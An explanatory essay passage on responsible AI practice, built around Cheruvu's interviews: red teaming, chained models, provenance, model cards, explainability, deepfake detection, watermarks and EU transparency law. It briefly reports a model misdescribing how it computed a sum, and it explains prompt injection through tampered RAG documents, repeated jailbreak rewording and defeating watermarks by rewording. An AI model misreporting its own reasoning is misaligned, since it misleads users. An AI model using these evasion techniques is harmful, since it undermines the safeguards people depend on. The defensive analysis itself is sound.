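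*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, an NLP Summit talk, goes further and argues that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, at the retrieval stage as well as in the writing. It draws on proofs that no program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds. But proofs about every possible question do not give an error rate for a particular product. For example, a clinic whose chatbot handles 50 common questions can have a nurse approve all 50 answers in advance. The talk is more persuasive against Shiledarbaxi's suggestion that a general-purpose system might "eliminate" hallucinations.

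### Red teaming

RAG also lets an attacker who can alter a document in the database hide instructions there, which the model may read and follow. The ACL tutorial lists such tampering as a security risk. Red teaming, which means testing a system with inputs an adversary might send, should therefore cover the documents as well as the user's messages.

Cheruvu brought up red teaming when her interviewer described a company chatbot fine-tuned on private data. She wanted developers to learn how the model behaves under attack, including whether it is biased, and named prompt injection as one technique. A red team chooses which harms to test for, writes attacks, records which ones succeed and tries again after each repair. Repeated attempts make a successful attack much more likely. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and each rewording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 20 versions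 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

She added that the computing power needed is "another story". For a small model, it is manageable. If a team ran 400 jailbreaks, as many as Kaya used, 20 times each to allow for changing outputs, it would get 8,000 answers. At 25 seconds each, one laptop would need more than two days to produce them, using well under a dollar's worth of electricity. A person who spends 30 seconds judging each answer would need 67 hours. Another LLM can do most of the judging, but people still have to check a sample of its decisions. The team also has to repeat the work after changing the model, the compression or the filter, and even then it can show only that its own attacks failed.

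### Chained models

Cheruvu demonstrated chained LLMs, which she called a form of composite AI, her term for combining several models in one application. In a chain, one model's mistake can carry through to later models. If three steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

Chains of LLM calls become less reliable as they get longer. According to jedi.be's *Bringing GenAI from promise to production*, a single user question may turn into a dozen LLM calls. If each call independently succeeds 95% of the time, all twelve succeed only 54% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each call would need a success rate of about 99.6%.

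Real errors are rarely independent. If all three models fail on the same difficult questions, the chain's accuracy may be higher than 86%, up to 95%. A later model may also detect an earlier mistake, but perhaps more often it will produce persuasive text based on that mistake.

Checking between steps reduces errors. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors at each step and the program then retries that step once, with the same 95% chance of success. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1.2%, and all three steps are right about 96% of the time. A check only at the end would have to catch errors from the first step after two more models had used them as input.

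In VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, Kari Briski, an executive at Nvidia, Cheruvu's later employer, says that guardrails now have to cover a "total system" rather than one model. Briski was promoting its guardrail software, but her point is sound. It matters most when a chain ends in an action. Some of the agents that Shiledarbaxi describes can send emails and publish web pages, so a filter has to check an email before the agent sends it.

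### Does ethics review slow innovation?

When Intel's interviewer asked Cheruvu whether a code of ethics slows innovation, she said it does not. In her view, innovation is about aims such as a better quality of life, and respecting human rights and knowing why one is using a technology are part of that. She accepted that reviews take time and that getting to market quickly matters, but she thought a review need not get in the way if it sticks to minimum requirements, runs efficiently and can change with the technology.

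A critic could reply that a review has to delay or stop some products, or there is no point in having one. Calling responsibility a part of innovation does not shorten the wait for people who would have benefited from a delayed product. Her argument also depends mostly on the condition "if it is efficient", but she gave no figures for how long Intel's reviews take. Reviewers have a reason to be slow, since they are more likely to be blamed for a harmful product than for a late one.

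Cheruvu's own experience partly supports the critic. In 2022 she admitted that she had published research without sharing the data, partly because a lengthy review might have let others publish first. She avoided the delay, but other researchers could not check her results against the data.

Cheruvu defends her position better in her remarks on timing and risk. She described soap dispensers whose sensors failed to detect darker-skinned hands, and said the makers should have found the fault during design and development, not after release. A few tests on people with different skin tones would have cost far less than replacing installed dispensers.

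Ranking projects by risk keeps the total work down. Suppose a company has 20 AI projects, and one of them, a hiring tool, has a fault that would take 30 weeks to repair after release. Reviewing every project for two weeks would take 40 weeks and save 30. Reviewing only the five riskiest would take 10 weeks and save the same 30, as long as the hiring tool is one of the five. This calculation leaves out the harm to rejected applicants, which could justify reviewing the hiring tool even if the review saved the company no time.

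## Telling users what a model is and where its output came from

A company can test and review a chatbot carefully without telling users anything useful about it. In her 2022 interview with Intel, Cheruvu suggested "a little manual" that explains what an AI model does and where it typically fails. Someone who gives voice commands to a kiosk would also want to know where the recording goes and whether anyone could use it against them. She preferred that the kiosk itself answer these questions instead of sending the user to a website.

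### Where the training data came from

When her interviewer asked about image generators that imitate living artists, Cheruvu talked about training data. She thought the law was still immature, but that developers could start by finding out where their data comes from, limiting it to images they can use responsibly, and keeping a record of it, usually called provenance. Her plan would fail if developers released models trained on huge datasets "all mangled together", because nobody could then trace a picture or credit its source.

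Popular models had already failed to meet this condition. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on part of LAION, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. LAION gives each picture's web address, but the address doesn't show who owns the picture or whether the owner agreed to its use. The training data for Llama 2, one of the white paper's examples, is harder to trace because Meta said only that it used two trillion tokens from publicly available sources and did not list them. So a developer who follows the Llama 2 example in Cheruvu's white paper cannot meet the standard she had set two years earlier.

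The training-data summaries the EU now requires will help a little, but the official template covers the most heavily scraped websites rather than individual works, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to publishing which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they use. A photographer can then block those crawlers, which protects new pictures but not those already in a dataset.

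Cheruvu's standard is more realistic for the data a company adds itself, such as fine-tuning examples or the documents in a RAG database. The company can record who wrote each document, when, and under what license. It should also record what it removed because, as Cheruvu pointed out, a data scientist who deletes a record as an outlier, perhaps because it doesn't fit their view of the world, can bias a dataset even if all its sources were sound.

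### Model cards and disclaimers

In 2023 Cheruvu told Intel that model cards were one of her favorite parts of ethical AI. A model card is a short document stating a model's purpose, assumptions, training, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018. Cheruvu's description also includes how the company will use the model in deployment. The maker of a general-purpose model can't supply that information, so the deployer needs its own card.

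The card below applies Cheruvu's idea to an invented city library that runs a chatbot on its own computers. She did not write the card, and its test figures are made up.

| Entry | Library chatbot |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering questions about opening hours, loans and events |
| Not for | Medical, legal or financial advice |
| Assumptions | Users write in English; staff update the documents weekly |
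| Model | Open model with 7 billion parameters (weights), compressed to 4 bits with AWQ |
| Training data | Web text that the developer does not list; no library records |
| Correct answers to 500 library questions | Original 455 (91%); compressed 445 (89%) |
| Refusals of 200 harmful requests | Original 190 (95%); compressed 158 (79%) |
| Known faults | Sometimes gives last season's hours |
| Tested | This compressed file, without the content filter, November 2026 |

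The two accuracy scores are so close that the difference could be chance. But the compressed copy answers 42 harmful requests and the original answers 10, so a library that copied the original's refusal rate onto its card would understate the problem by a factor of four. The nine dangerous copies in Kadadekar's study had the same fault. The card also has to identify the exact file, because other 4-bit copies may not have this fault.

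Few library visitors will read a model card, which is more useful to developers and buyers. For users, Cheruvu mentioned disclaimers and statements of a product's intent. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. "Please phone to confirm holiday hours" is much more useful, though correcting the hours would be better still. The library can write that notice only because it tested the chatbot and found that it gets holiday hours wrong.

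### Explaining a result

Cheruvu uses "explainability" to mean showing what goes on inside a model, including its internal representations (the numbers it computes between input and output), the data it draws on and the weight it gives each feature. Her definition also includes an interface that shows users why they are seeing a particular prediction.

The saliency maps her team built at Intel suit image classifiers well. In the simplest kind, a program calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's score for "burrito" and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. For the cat in a blanket, the map might highlight the folds of the blanket, which would give the developers a good idea of what went wrong.

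The same calculation can score each token in an LLM's prompt, but the result is harder to use. A classifier makes one prediction per picture, while a 200-token answer involves 200 predictions, each with its own map. A map also shows which words mattered but not how. Suppose the library's documents say "not open on Sundays" and the chatbot tells a visitor that the library is open on Sundays. The map may highlight "open" and "Sundays", but the developers still won't know why "not" had so little effect.

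Newer methods are designed to trace how a model computes its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. An LLM can therefore give a wrong account of how it reached a right answer, and an interface that presents that account as the real reason could mislead users. Tracing is not ready to replace such accounts, because it gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

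The most practical way to explain a RAG chatbot's answer is to show users the passages it retrieved, so that they can check the answer against them. This doesn't prove that the model relied on those passages, but a developer can test that by removing one passage at a time and rerunning the question. With five passages and 25 seconds per answer, the test takes about two minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough for investigating a complaint but too slow to do for every user.

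### Deepfakes and generated news

In 2022, an interviewer asked Cheruvu whether generative AI and deepfakes were the same thing or differed in how people use the technology. She said they differed because they relied on different models. That was partly true when most deepfakes came from specialized face-swapping software, but the interviewer's suggestion has proved more accurate. The AI Act defines a deepfake by its content, as an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The same diffusion model can make a cartoon dragon and a fake photograph of a politician, but only the photograph is a deepfake.

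Her other remarks are closer to this definition. She saw possible good uses for deepfakes in education but many more opportunities for misinformation. Her former Intel colleague Ilke Demir, who worked on detecting deepfakes, has also discussed "deepfakes for good" and generative AI's lack of controls and transparency on the podcast Pondering AI.

Cheruvu was also worried about generated text. On an Intel podcast in about 2020, she had already asked how the public would learn that an algorithm, not a person, had made something. In 2022 she said that readers can't really tell generated news from human writing, and that this could spread misinformation. As possible remedies, she raised AI models that detect other models' output and older techniques from cryptography.

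### Detectors and content credentials

Demir's detector at Intel, FakeCatcher, looks for the slight color changes that blood flow causes in a real face. Intel claimed 96% accuracy in 2022, but when the BBC tried the detector in 2023, FakeCatcher labeled several real videos as fake. Cheruvu had wondered whether detection would become a competition between models, and detectors have struggled to keep up. For a 2025 benchmark, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that people had circulated online. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on these than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

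Text detectors look for phrasing that is common in AI writing. People can write the same way, so false accusations are a serious problem. Cheruvu mentioned students who have AI write their essays. If a detector flags 1% of human work as AI-written, a school that checks 1,000 honest essays will falsely accuse about ten students.

Content credentials use cryptography. A camera or program computes a hash, a short number that depends on the whole file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the file, its hash no longer matches the signed one. Richardson, Google's head of trust and safety, describes how the industry standard, C2PA, can help show whether a photo came from a camera, editing software or a generative model.

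The signature is hard to forge, but many websites strip it from pictures when users upload them, and screenshots don't include it. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a picture is real. Credentials are probably most useful to people who want others to believe them, such as a news photographer who can show an editor the signed original.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), an LLM often has several equally good next words, such as "grey" and "overcast", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether the sequence of choices matches it.

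Longer texts give stronger evidence. As a simplified example, suppose the key splits the possible next words into two equal groups, differently at each step, and the model takes 60% of its words from the first group, where chance would give 50%. In a 50-word text, that is 30 words instead of 25, and about one human text in ten would score that high by luck. In a 400-word text, it is 240 instead of 200, and only about one human text in 25,000 would score that high.

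Uuk reports that the drafters of the EU's code on marking AI content set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, below which watermarking could harm the writing. Short posts are therefore a gap in the defense against fake news. Factual statements leave little room for a watermark at any length because they allow little choice of words. For example, only one word correctly completes the title of Newton's *Principia*. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, but light editing probably does not.

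A watermark can also mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could cause them to be marked as AI work. The risk is small for light proofreading, because Claude chooses few of the words. But a translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote every sentence of the original. The watermark also doesn't show whether the text is true.

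This kind of watermark works by controlling random choices, and the loop in Cheruvu's white paper makes none. Developers who follow the paper would have to switch to random sampling, which would bring back the "changing outputs" she complained about, or find another way to mark the text.

### What EU law now requires

That choice matters in Europe, where the AI Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. The European Commission divides them between providers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them:

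| Who | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a generative system | Put machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Label it | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer who publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

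The law firm William Fry notes that these duties apply fully to open-source systems and that a generative system built on someone else's model must mark its output. If the invented library were in the EU, it would have to tell visitors that they are talking to AI and ensure the chatbot's answers are marked. The European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, so code from a coding assistant would not need a mark.

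Because the labeling rule exempts reviewed text, it only partly addresses Cheruvu's worry about generated news. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it. Readers then won't know that AI wrote it, though they will have someone to hold responsible for mistakes. A careless or dishonest website can also claim to have reviewed its articles, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

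The law is much stricter about intimate deepfakes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers general image generators if such images are foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A developer who puts an unrestricted image model into a product could therefore break the law without intending any such use. The same regulation delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education until December 2027.

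### What attackers can learn

Cheruvu kept returning to the conflict between transparency and security. When her 2022 interviewer proposed disclosing how much of a dataset is synthetic, meaning generated instead of collected, she agreed but warned that an attacker who knows about the synthetic samples could engineer inputs to match them. A manual that lists a system's failures carries a similar risk. Her example was a patient who wants a monitoring system to tell his doctor and family that he has taken his medicine when he hasn't. If he reads in the manual that the camera often mistakes mints for pills, he could take a mint instead.

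She said several teams should challenge one another's solutions to such conflicts, but she offered no rule for settling them. One reasonable compromise is to publish how often each kind of failure occurs and keep the inputs that cause it private. The library can report on the card that the chatbot answered 42 harmful requests without printing them, and show them to a security auditor. Hiding the model's name would protect it less, because an attacker can download the common open models and try attacks on each.

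Confidence scores can help a user judge whether to trust a prediction, but as Cheruvu explained on the earlier Intel podcast, they also help an attacker reconstruct the model. A company could show "high" or "low" instead of an exact number, which gives users most of the benefit and reveals less to an attacker.

Watermarks involve the same trade-off. If Anthropic published its key, anyone could check a text, but forgers could also put Claude's mark on text that Claude never wrote. In August 2026 the company planned to keep the key secret and offer detection as an online service. Someone could still reword a passage and resubmit it until the service no longer detected the watermark. Limiting the number of checks would slow this down, but it would also hinder a newsroom with thousands of documents to check.
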